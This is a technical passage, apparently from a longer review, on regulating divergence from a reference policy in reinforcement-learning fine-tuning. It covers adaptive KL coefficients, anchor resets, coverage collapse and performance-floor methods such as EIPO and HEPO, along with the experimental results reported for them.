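Designers can also loosen the constraint only on particular tokens. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) does so for "critical tokens", the few that determine whether an answer is correct. It tests this on an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model that first learns to add numbers up to a certain length and is then trained with reinforcement learning to add longer ones. Most tokens need no exploration, but a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. This approach suits a reward that checks the answer exactly. With a learned proxy, the policy might use the same tokens to exploit errors in the reward.

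*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) describes DualLoop-DPO, a method that adjusts $\beta$ using two signals. A slow loop tracks a running average of the KL divergence and raises or lowers $\beta$ to keep that average near a target of 0.04 nats. A fast loop temporarily raises $\beta$ on batches where the policy's predictions have high entropy, meaning the policy spreads probability over many options. At the default setting, an entropy value of 1 multiplies $\beta$ by five.

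This is harder to interpret than a controller in PPO, because $\beta$ has two effects in DPO. A larger $\beta$ keeps the ideal policy closer to the anchor, but it also multiplies the gradient, which makes early updates larger. Chai attributes excessive drift to a high $\beta$, yet the slow loop raises $\beta$ when the divergence is too high. That correction works only if the pull toward the anchor outweighs the effect of larger updates, which is not obvious in a run of 120 steps. The fast loop may also help mainly by making updates larger. Its signal is based on the policy's uncertainty, which is not direct evidence of errors in the preference data.

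With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, two language-model judges preferred DualLoop-DPO's answers to those of DPO with a fixed $\beta$ in 86% of comparisons. Both judges also preferred it to Beta-DPO and Epsilon-DPO, which also adapt $\beta$, but one did so about 91% of the time and the other only about 64%. Training used about 300 preference pairs and one random seed.

The comparison with a fixed $\beta$ may also be too favourable to DualLoop-DPO. Chai tried three fixed values and chose 0.2, the largest, so a larger one might have done better. In that initial test, the fixed-$\beta$ policy beat the starting model in 92% of comparisons according to one judge and 84% according to the other. DualLoop-DPO's combined figure, on a larger set of prompts, was 87%, so it did not clearly improve on the fixed $\beta$. The settings were tuned on the same kind of data as the main test, so the method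 also depended on judgments of quality, although these came only from language models. On a separate set of safety prompts, every version of DPO did worse than the starting model, and DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of comparisons with it. Neither loop could correct this decline, because entropy and KL divergence don't measure safety.

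## Moving the anchor during training

Designers can move the anchor instead of weakening the penalty. In a *reference reset*, they replace the anchor with a copy of the current policy. The measured distance drops to zero, so the policy can move away again without lowering $\beta$. In a run with several resets, each stage after the first penalises distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage.

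### The ideal reset

If training solves every stage exactly, each stage tilts the previous policy by the same factor, $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$, so the tilts add up as they do for small exact updates. After $i$ stages,

$$\pi_i\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{i\tilde R/\beta}=\pi_0\,e^{\tilde R/(\beta/i)}.$$

After $i$ ideal stages, the policy is the optimum for one fixed anchor with the coefficient $\beta/i$, as Ackermann and colleagues also derive. For example, five ideal stages at $\beta=0.3$ end at the same policy as one long run at $\beta=0.06$.

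The match goes further than the final policy. In stage $i$, the anchor's log-probability is $\log\pi_0+(i-1)\tilde R/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the penalised objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\tilde R-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{i-1}}\Big]=i\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\tilde R-\frac{\beta}{i}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

If the earlier stages reached their optimum, resetting the anchor gives the same objective as keeping the original anchor and lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$, except for a factor of $i$. Adam, the optimiser that Ackermann and colleagues used, largely cancels this factor. If resets do better than the matching schedule in practice, the reason must be that real training doesn't reach the optimum, so the copied policy differs from the exact tilted one and the reset builds those differences into the new anchor.

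### Summaries scored by a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summarising Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of the true reward. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries from the starting policy, and they trained the proxy on these labels. They then used the gold model to compare the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones. The policies were Pythia and Qwen 2.5 language models, and most runs used a variant of GRPO. In runs with resets, the anchor usually moved every 200 training steps.

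| Win rate against human-written summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed anchor | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed anchor | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

With resets, the smaller Pythia policy gained 60 percentage points over its starting policy, compared with 44 with a fixed anchor, and overtook the larger Pythia policy trained with a fixed anchor. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy did equally well with or without resets. Each setting has only one figure, with no spread across random seeds, but the three improvements under GRPO range from 8 to 16 points.

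The runs with resets used much stronger penalties. For the smaller Pythia policy, Ackermann and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed anchor and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. When they plotted the gold score against the divergence from the starting policy, no coefficient they tried with a fixed anchor matched the resets. Gao and colleagues had found that changing $\beta$ only moved a policy along one frontier, whereas moving the anchor seems to raise the frontier.

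A schedule that kept the original anchor and used $\beta/i$ in stage $i$ did notably better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than resetting the anchor. Some of the benefit of resetting therefore seems to come from starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it, and the rest must come from the anchor's new position. The schedule's gain over a constant $\beta$ is evidence that annealing can help even with a learned proxy.

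Ackermann and colleagues also compared a policy trained with a fixed anchor at $\beta=0.06$ to one trained with resets at $\beta=0.3$. By step 1,200, the two had similar proxy rewards, roughly as the equivalence predicts, but the policy trained with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. The advantage of resets therefore did not come from a higher proxy reward.

Resets did little for DPO. Adding them gives a method called trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), whose results differed from ordinary DPO's by −1.4 to +1.8 points. TR-DPO was invented for a different purpose, to keep DPO from lowering the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one, as it often does. Ackermann and colleagues note that policies trained on their own samples, as in GRPO, do not have this problem, so preventing it can't explain why resets help GRPO.

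### Flat regions of the proxy

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead the policy to regions where the proxy is more accurate. They argue that a small training gradient suggests a flat region, where slightly different network weights would earn about the same proxy reward. Under some assumptions, a policy in a flat region rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy scores. Such a pair would suggest an error in the proxy if the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses.

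The last step has an exact form. A reward model predicts which of two responses a judge will prefer by passing the difference in their scores through the logistic function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its loss is the average negative log-probability that it gives to the judge's actual choices. Suppose that the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than $a$, but that in a share $P$ of the policy's pairs the responses are similar and their proxy scores differ by more than $K$, where $K>a$. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy's loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

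$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(a)\big)^2\,P.$$

If $a=0.5$, $K=3$ and a tenth of pairs are this sharp, the excess is at least 0.022 nats.

The measurements from a Pythia run fit this account. At the start of each stage, the gradient jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the proxy's loss on the policy's current summaries and the sharpness, measured directly as the largest drop in proxy reward among 32 random changes to the weights. The next stage then began from a policy whose summaries the proxy ranked more accurately. This would explain why stages need to continue after the reward stops rising. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the length of the stages, longer ones generally gave a better trade-off between gold reward and distance, but stages of 400 steps needed too much compute for regular use.

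The proof covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise, which language models do not do. It also needs a measure of similarity between responses, and no measure is agreed on for text. The measurements are correlations within a run, and a gradient tends to shrink as any stage of training settles, however the proxy's accuracy changes. The experiments with an explicit gradient penalty are better evidence, because they changed the gradient directly and improved the true reward without any anchor.

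### Losing the best response during training

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a separate reason for resets, which applies even when the reward is correct. They leave out proxy error and study how many training steps a policy needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward.

The answer depends on *coverage*, which they measure by the average number of samples needed to see one optimal response:

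$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{optimal responses}\mid x)}\right].$$

A low value means good coverage. If the best response becomes very rare during training, a policy that learns from its own samples almost stops improving, even if the anchor produced that response often. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*.

#### An example with good coverage at the start

A simple example with one prompt proves that coverage collapse can happen. The best response earns a reward of 1 and has probability 1/6 under the anchor. A rival response earns $1-3\epsilon$ and has probability 1/3. The other half of the probability is spread evenly over at least $1/\epsilon$ worthless responses.

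With a fixed anchor, the penalty has to be very weak. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, a policy must give the best response at least twice as often as the rival, whereas the anchor gives it half as often. The ratio of the two therefore has to grow fourfold. The exact solution multiplies that ratio by $e^{3\epsilon/\beta}$, so

$$\beta\;\le\;\frac{3\epsilon}{\log 4}\approx 2.2\,\epsilon.$$

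A penalty this weak has little effect early in training. Plain policy gradient, the method underlying PPO and GRPO, raises each response's score in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the average reward starts at 0.49. The best response's reward is 0.51 above that and the rival's is 0.48 above. But the rival is twice as likely, so its score rises by 0.16 times the learning rate, while the best response's rises by 0.085 times the learning rate. Both take probability from the worthless responses, so the average reward keeps rising even as the rival becomes more likely relative to the best response. Once the rival dominates, the best response gets tiny updates because it has become rare.

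The theorem applies for any $\epsilon$ up to 1/64, any fixed learning rate $\alpha$ up to 1/5, and any penalty coefficient, including zero. If the policy stays within $\epsilon$ of the best reward from step $T$ onwards, then at some earlier step its coverage was between $\tfrac17e^{1/(4\sqrt\epsilon)}$ and $3e^{1/(4\sqrt\epsilon)}$, and

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\epsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\epsilon}.$$

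The next table evaluates these formulas at the highest learning rate.

| Accuracy ε | Largest workable β | At some step, the policy gives the best response once in | Least number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 1.7 to 37 samples | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0022 | 390 to 8,100 samples | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00022 | 10 to 220 billion samples | 57 billion |

The bound is uninformative about reaching 99% of the best reward, but it becomes enormous for the last hundredth of a percent. Huang and colleagues assume exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared network weights can explain its size. Best-of-$n$ sampling from the same anchor would find the best response in about six attempts. The theorem shows that hard cases exist, but not that most training problems resemble them.

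#### How resets keep the best response in reach

With resets, no stage has to reach the best reward by itself, so $\beta$ can stay large. The exact solution after $t$ stages maximises the average reward minus $\beta/t$ for each nat of distance from the original anchor. One policy it has to match is the anchor conditioned on giving an optimal response, which earns the highest reward and is $\log(1/p)$ nats away, where $p$ is the anchor's probability of an optimal response. For a single prompt, the shortfall after $t$ stages is therefore at most

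$$\frac{\beta}{t}\log\frac1p.$$

With $p=1/6$ and $\beta=1$, it drops below 0.01 after 180 stages. The best response also becomes more likely at every stage, so the policy keeps learning from it.

In practice, training solves each stage only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same guarantee holds if each stage ends close enough to its exact solution. For most prompts, every policy in the run then gives an optimal response at least half as often as the original anchor did. But the permitted error is extremely small. For the same $p$, $\beta$ and accuracy, the theorem requires 249 stages, each ending within about $6\times10^{-9}$ nats of its exact solution. Huang and colleagues also show that a simplified PPO, with a KL penalty and resets but no clipping, can meet this condition in a number of steps that grows only as $1/\epsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The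 proof covers policies that adjust one linear layer on top of fixed features, and it treats each response as a single action. It is not known whether the result holds for a whole network that writes long responses.

The results of a small simulation were less extreme than the theorem's. It had a best response worth 1, a rival worth 0.8 and 100 worthless responses, and training again used exact gradients. With a fixed anchor and $\beta=0.042$, the policy took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. With $\beta=1.28$, it took 2,911 steps when the anchor was reset every 100 steps and 520 when it was reset every 10. Huang and colleagues had widened the gap between the best response and its rival to make the collapse easier to see, so these figures illustrate the speed-up but don't estimate its size for language models.

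#### Which explanation fits the summaries

Coverage explains why training with strong penalties and resets can reach a high reward sooner than training with a weak penalty from the start, but not why Ackermann and colleagues found a higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward. The theory assumes the reward is correct, so it does not distinguish between the two. Coverage also gives little reason to prefer resets to the $\beta/i$ schedule. If each stage comes close to its optimum, both methods optimize almost the same objective up to scale, so the schedule should preserve the best response about as well as resets do.

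The results on stage length also differ. Short stages were fastest in the simulation with a correct reward, but long stages gave better summaries. This fits the idea that long stages let the policy settle where the proxy is accurate, which matters only when the proxy has errors. The flat-region explanation therefore accounts for more of the evidence on learned reward models, even though its proof is further from real language models.

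Both explanations fit the weak results for TR-DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO has no sharp peaks for resets to avoid because it trains no separate reward model. DPO also learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so its training signal does not disappear when the policy stops producing good responses. It therefore needs resets less to preserve coverage.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

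NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project kept a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improving over about 16,000 GPU-hours by resetting the anchor and optimiser during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the method. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and programs scored the answers. The team included a KL penalty, with $\beta=0.0001$, because it stabilised training and kept the model's outputs varied. But as training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. So when validation scores fell or stopped rising, the team replaced the anchor with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser.

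Training took place in eight consecutive runs. Towards the end of the first run, training became unstable and validation scores fell. For the second, the team reset the anchor and the optimiser but otherwise kept the same set-up, and the scores rose again. This is the clearest evidence from ProRL that a reset can restart progress, although resetting the optimiser may explain part of the recovery. Later runs also added new data, a penalty for answers that never ended, more samples per problem and a longer context. The final gains over the starting model averaged 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but they reflect the combined effect of the whole training recipe and don't measure what the resets contributed.

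It is surprising that such a small penalty could hold the model back, because at $\beta=0.0001$ one point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, and the exact solution would give up almost no reward to stay close to the anchor. The way the program estimates the divergence may explain the problem. *Scaling Up RL* uses the formula $\rho-\log\rho-1$, where $\rho$ is the anchor's probability of a sampled output divided by the policy's. If the policy samples an output that is 9,000 times as likely under the anchor, the estimate is about 9,000 and the penalty about 0.9, which is comparable to a normalised reward. A reset returns every ratio to 1 and removes such spikes.

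Ackermann and colleagues doubt that resets help mainly by keeping the penalty from dominating. If that were the main reason, a weaker penalty or the $\beta/i$ schedule should work as well as resets, but neither did on the summaries. Those runs used a learned proxy, however. When a program checks the outputs to set the reward, there are fewer proxy errors to avoid, so keeping the penalty from dominating could matter more.

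Other reasoning projects have also used moving anchors. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's developers reset the anchor periodically, while Kimi K1.5 and K2's developers built the reset into the training loss. In each round, the Kimi method fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the current one to the reward, which keeps the two close without a separate penalty. Accounts of Kimi K2 may conflict because its recipe has no fixed anchor but still pulls each new policy towards the previous one.

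### What resets give up

After several resets, the penalty no longer limits the distance from the original anchor, which can grow much faster than the sum of the distances moved in each stage. If proxy scores are normally distributed under the original anchor and each stage is optimized exactly, every stage moves the policy the same distance, but after $k$ stages the policy is $k^2$ times that distance from the original anchor. Ten stages of 0.1 nats each end 10 nats from it.

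The original anchor matters because the designers know most about the proxy there. Writing $\lambda=1/\beta$ for the total strength of the tilt, the true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(R,\tilde R).$$

A small further stage therefore improves the true reward only if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the *current* policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is based on a good correlation under the original anchor, which does not guarantee a good correlation at later stages.

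In the three-response example with $\beta=4$ in every stage, the correlation falls from 0.27 under the original anchor to 0.13 after one stage and −0.02 after two. The true reward rises from 0.200 to 0.216 and then 0.221, but a third stage lowers it to 0.210. With a fixed anchor at $\beta=4$, it would have stayed at 0.216. Designers could check the correlation before each reset by asking people to score a sample of the current policy's responses.

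#### Do proxy errors accumulate?

The results from Ackermann and colleagues are mixed. On the summaries, the proxy became more accurate again towards the end of each stage, so its errors did not just accumulate. But with resets, they never saw the proxy's loss fall below its value on the starting policy's responses, whereas it did under a strong gradient penalty. The resets seem to have limited the decline in accuracy without reversing it.

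Resets were less successful in the group's instruction-following experiments, where GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge. For a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with a fixed anchor. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, it was 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with a fixed anchor. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process, including reward model training, three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

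| Win rate, 1.5B policy | First repetition | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |

Resets beat the fixed anchor only in the third repetition, which had the most accurate reward model. One would expect this pattern if moving away from the original anchor is more dangerous with a poor proxy, but three repetitions are too few to establish it. The 3-billion-parameter runs were also too short to test resets well, since they lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval.

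#### Keeping some hold on the original anchor

One precaution is to move the anchor only when there is new evidence about the proxy. DeepSeek did this with an earlier model, DeepSeekMath, resetting the anchor when it retrained the reward model. If the new training data include the current policy's responses, the proxy has been checked on the kind of responses the new anchor produces. Restarting every round from the base policy, as in the simulations of iterated RLHF, is even more cautious.

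Designers can also make the move more gradual or partly undo it. EMA Policy Gradient uses a running average of the policy's weights as the anchor, so the anchor follows the policy at a delay. This still sets no limit on the total distance. Elastic Reset changes the policy instead of the anchor. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with a running average of its recent weights and restarts that average from the original model. This pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

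A third possibility is to penalise distance from both the original anchor and the current policy, with separate coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. If $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of a stage, the exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_0^{\,\beta_0/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}\;\pi_t^{\,\beta_1/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}\;e^{\tilde R/(\beta_0+\beta_1)}.$$

Each stage moves the policy only a small step because the two penalties add up, but repeated stages converge to $\pi_0\,e^{\tilde R/\beta_0}$, the optimum for a fixed anchor at $\beta_0$. In the three-response example with $\beta_0=2.15$ and $\beta_1=4$, the true reward after eight stages is 0.22, very close to the highest that any tilt by this proxy can reach. With resets alone at $\beta=4$, the true reward after eight stages would be −0.167.

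The second penalty therefore controls how the policy changes during training, while the first determines where it can end up. Designers still have to choose $\beta_0$, and a large value would again block the gains that resets allow. In Huang and colleagues' example, $\beta_0$ would again have to be below about $2.2\,\epsilon$ for the policy to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward.

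## Requiring better performance instead of closeness

A weaker penalty and a moving anchor still constrain the policy's distance from the anchor rather than its performance. If designers can measure the true reward during training, they can instead require the policy to score at least as high on it as the anchor does, however differently it behaves. This is most useful when the true reward is too sparse to learn from. A simulated robot learning to open a cabinet might get 1 point for success and 0 otherwise, and an untrained robot almost never succeeds. Designers therefore add a *heuristic reward*, a hand-written proxy that gives points at every step, for example for moving the hand towards the handle.

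### Two constraints that can disagree

Suppose the robot's only decision in each attempt is whether to grip the handle overhand or underhand. Overhand grips succeed 60% of the time and underhand grips 95%. The anchor uses the underhand grip in 10% of attempts, so it succeeds 63.5% of the time. The next table compares a divergence budget of 0.5 nats with a floor at the anchor's success rate.

| Underhand grips | Success rate | KL (nats) | Within the budget | Above the floor |
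|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (anchor) | 63.5% | 0 | yes | yes (equal) |
| 0% | 60% | 0.11 | yes | no |
| 40% | 74% | 0.31 | yes | yes |
| 100% | 95% | 2.30 | no | yes |

The best available policy always uses the underhand grip, but it exceeds the budget, and policies within the budget succeed at most about 77% of the time. A policy that never uses the grip stays close to the anchor but performs worse.

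However, a floor protects only what the true reward measures. If the underhand grip scratched the door and the reward didn't count scratches, a policy that always used the grip could still meet the floor. A budget would have limited the number of scratches.

### An anchor trained on the task reward

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), the method in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, applies a performance floor to agents trained with bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations in Atari games, where the true reward is the game score. In a small navigation test, the points were at the top of the map, but objects in a corridor at the bottom changed position in every episode, so the corridor always seemed new. Agents trained on points plus the bonus got distracted by the corridor and scored lower than agents trained on points alone.

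The ideal floor is the best possible task reward. Nobody knows its value in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its current score as the floor. EIPO multiplies the task reward by $1+\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ when the exploring policy scores below the anchor and lowering it when the exploring policy scores above. In the navigation test, $\alpha$ fell for about the first half-million steps, which gave the bonus more influence. It rose again after about a million steps, once the agent had found the points.

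In tests on 61 games, with at least five random seeds per game, a fixed-weight bonus beat training on the score alone with a probability of 49%. EIPO beat training on the score alone with a probability of 65%, and beat a schedule that gradually removed the bonus with a probability of 59%. In most games $\alpha$ rose over the run, but in some it fell, so no single schedule would have suited them all.

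One of the alternatives tested, Decoupled-RND, also trains a policy on the task reward alone, but it keeps the two policies close by penalising the KL divergence between them instead of setting a performance floor. In games where the bonus normally helps, Decoupled-RND averaged 1.54 and EIPO averaged 435.56, with scores normalised by those of PPO trained on the game score. A policy trained on the score alone rarely finds any points in these games, so staying close to it probably gives up much of the benefit of exploring.

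The direction of this gap is more informative than its size. Decoupled-RND used a fixed penalty weight, and a smaller weight might have done better. The averages are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 109 to 875 for EIPO. A plain bonus with normalised task rewards averaged 427.08, so EIPO did not clearly improve on it in these games. Its main advantage was avoiding the losses that the bonus causes in other games.

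EIPO still needs the two policies to be fairly similar, because it uses one policy's runs to estimate how well the other would do. It clips large differences in their action probabilities, as PPO does between updates. Closeness makes the estimates more reliable but is not part of the goal. The gains were less consistent with a different exploration bonus, so the settings for $\alpha$ may depend on the bonus.

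*TGRL* (2023) extends the approach to a student that learns from both a teacher and the task reward. In one test environment, students reached a 100% success rate even when the teacher succeeded only 40% of the time. In a harder one, where a standard algorithm without a teacher never succeeded, students outperformed weak teachers but did not reach 100%. In the earlier kickstarting experiments, a student trained with a constant penalty for differing from the teacher did barely better than the teacher.

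### An anchor trained on the heuristic reward

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) builds on EIPO but uses a different anchor. Its method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), compares the policy with one trained only on the heuristic reward. In complex robot tasks, a policy trained only on the heuristic reward is usually much better at the task than one trained on the sparse task reward.

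Let $r$ be the task reward at each step and $h$ the heuristic reward. $J(\pi)$ and $H(\pi)$ are their expected totals over a run, and $\pi_H$ is the policy trained to maximise $H$. HEPO seeks

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H).$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\alpha\ge0$ turns the constraint into part of the objective:

$$\min_{\alpha\ge0}\;\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+H(\pi)+\alpha\,\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_H)\big).$$

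If the policy violates the floor, the last bracket is negative, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the violation more costly. If the policy is above the floor, the bracket is positive and the minimisation pushes $\alpha$ towards zero. Since $J(\pi_H)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the policy only has to maximise $(1+\alpha)J(\pi)+H(\pi)$. Both terms are sums over steps, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

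$$(1+\alpha)\,r+h.$$

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the same general method for constraints on a cost. It notes that for standard problems with fixed limits, alternately updating the policy and the multiplier converges to the constrained optimum given infinite data. HEPO's floor, however, changes as its anchor learns.

The derivative of the objective with respect to $\alpha$ is $J(\pi)-J(\pi_H)$, so gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

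$$\alpha\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \alpha-\eta\,\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_H)\big)\big\}.$$

Suppose that $\eta=0.5$ and $\alpha$ starts at zero. If the policy succeeds in 40% of attempts and its anchor in 60%, each update raises $\alpha$ by 0.1. After ten updates at this gap, $\alpha$ is 1 and the task reward has twice its original weight. If the policy then improves to 70%, each update lowers $\alpha$ by 0.05, and after twenty updates the two rewards have their original weights again. If the heuristic later makes the policy perform worse than its anchor, $\alpha$ rises again.

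HEPO trains both policies at the same time. Each collects half of the attempts, and both learn from all of them. The floor therefore rises as the heuristic policy $\pi_H$ gets better at the task. But if $\pi_H$ begins to exploit the heuristic and its task reward drops, the floor drops too, just when it is most needed. Using the anchor's best past score as the floor would avoid this, as long as that score was not a lucky estimate.

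#### The floor under perfect training

If training solved both problems exactly, HEPO's constraint would be unnecessary. Let $\pi$ maximise $J+H$ without any constraint. Then

$$J(\pi)+H(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H)+H(\pi_H)\quad\text{and}\quad H(\pi)\le H(\pi_H),$$

because no policy earns more heuristic reward than $\pi_H$. Together these give $J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H)$. The policy would meet the floor automatically, and $\alpha$ could stay at zero.

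Any benefit from HEPO's floor must therefore come from correcting imperfect training. The exact solution can also fall short of the best possible task reward, since it maximises the sum of the two rewards. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not theoretically guaranteed to reach the best policy for the task. EIPO's ideal constraint guarantees this, because it requires the highest task reward that any policy can earn.

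### Tests on simulated robots

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds for each method. In 24 tasks, robotic arms or hands had to reach a goal, such as opening a door or stacking blocks, and the task reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the other five, the task reward measured movement or tracking accuracy, so it was not sparse. The heuristic rewards came from the benchmarks, whose designers had carefully tuned them.

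HEPO beat training on the heuristic alone with a probability of 62%, and the confidence interval lay above 50%. It also had the highest typical score. Training on the task reward alone generally did worse than training with heuristics. Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight did slightly worse than using the heuristic alone, and EIPO did not beat the heuristic-only policy either.

HEPO improved on average, but the result does not guarantee improvement in each run. With a probability of 62%, HEPO still did no better in many comparisons, and the measure does not account for the size of each win or loss. The anchor in HEPO's constraint is also the heuristic policy from the same training run, which learns partly from the other policy's attempts. A separately trained heuristic policy may be better than this anchor.

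#### Heuristics written by students

A second experiment used less polished rewards. Twelve graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. They had only a short time to train policies, watch videos of them and revise the reward. Half tested their rewards with HEPO and half with PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit one algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained policies with both algorithms on all twelve final rewards.

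They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and PPO trained on the benchmark's expert-written heuristic scored 1. They averaged the middle half of the results to limit the effect of extreme runs. With the students' heuristics, PPO scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94. HEPO did significantly better than PPO with nine of the twelve rewards. Its probability of beating PPO was 73%, higher than with the expert rewards. This is what one would expect if a floor on task performance is more useful when the proxy is poor.

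Some of the students' rewards had badly chosen weights. One weighted the penalty on the robot's actions at 1, while the expert version used 7.5. Two others had the wrong sign on distance and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

HEPO still tended to perform better with a better heuristic. Across the twelve rewards, its average score had a correlation of 0.9 with the score of PPO trained on the heuristic alone. One possible explanation is that a poor heuristic produces a poor anchor, which sets a low performance floor and also collects half of the training data. All twelve rewards were for the same cabinet task, so the experiment does not show how well HEPO works with poor rewards in other tasks.

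### Why the task reward can set a low bar

In theory, an anchor trained on the task reward sets the highest possible floor, because no policy can score better than the best policy for that reward. In practice, the floor may be close to zero. If the robot almost never opens the cabinet by chance, a policy trained only on success has almost nothing to learn from, and almost any other policy then meets the floor.

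Lee and colleagues tested a change to HEPO's anchor in three tasks: making a four-legged robot run, opening a cabinet, and turning an object in a robotic hand. With an anchor trained on the task reward, the policy did better than one trained only on that reward, but notably worse than with the usual anchor. It sometimes did worse than a policy trained on the heuristic alone.

The update rule may explain why. Suppose the task-trained anchor succeeds 1% of the time, the heuristic-trained anchor 60%, and the current policy 20%. Compared with the task-trained anchor, the policy is 19 points ahead, so $\alpha$ falls to zero and the heuristic keeps its full weight. Compared with the heuristic-trained anchor, the policy is 40 points behind, so $\alpha$ rises and training puts more weight on success. A poor anchor also collects poor data, so the ablation does not show how much of the drop in performance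 came from the low floor.

A low floor did much less harm in the Atari games. In games where the task-only policy found few points, EIPO's floor was easy to pass and the exploration bonus could dominate, but the bonus helped there. Where points were easy to find, the task-only policy set a high floor that protected the score from the bonus. An anchor trained on the true reward is therefore suitable if the proxy does harm mainly in tasks where direct training already works. It gives little protection when the proxy is both necessary for learning and partly misleading, as a robot's heuristic can be.

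HEPO can also use exploration bonuses as its heuristic. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for its sparse rewards, it outperformed EIPO. It also took a fifth as many frames to match the published final score of PPO with the same bonus.

### Video recommendations: floors replaced by closeness

Engineers at the video company Kuaishou began with floors and replaced them with closeness. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, wanted a policy that maximised the time people spent watching without losing too many shares, downloads and comments. They wrote this as

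$$\max_\pi J_1(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\ge C_i\ \text{ for each other response } i,$$

where $J_1$ is watch time and $C_i$ is the lowest acceptable total for response $i$.

Unlike in the robot tasks, the main objective here is the dense signal and the responses that need protection are sparse. Watch time is available for every video, but the other responses are rare. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a public dataset of 68 million video views, people liked 1.61% of the videos shown, commented on 0.24%, and marked 0.048% as disliked. If a program adds these responses to watch time in a single reward, watch time can outweigh them. The engineers also found it hard to specify the levels $C_i$.

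To solve this, they first train a separate policy for each of the other responses, then train the main policy to increase watch time while limiting its KL divergence from each of these policies. If there is only one such policy, the exact update is the tilted anchor, with estimated future watch time as the reward. If there are several, the update tilts a weighted geometric average of them. Each anchor represents another goal, so limiting the distance from it is a substitute for setting a floor on that goal.

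#### Offline results

The first offline test used 257,932 hotel reviews, with a customer's overall rating as the main objective and ratings of seven particular aspects as the other objectives. The two-stage method and a method with one weighted objective both reached an overall rating of 3.99, compared with 3.92 for a policy that imitated the data. The two-stage method had the highest score on five of the seven aspects.

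On the video dataset, the two-stage method raised estimated watch time by 2.23% over a policy that imitated the data, compared with 1.70% for the weighted objective. It reduced dislikes by 19%, whereas the weighted objective increased them by 28%. All of these figures are offline estimates of what people would have done under a new policy, made by reweighting recorded choices.

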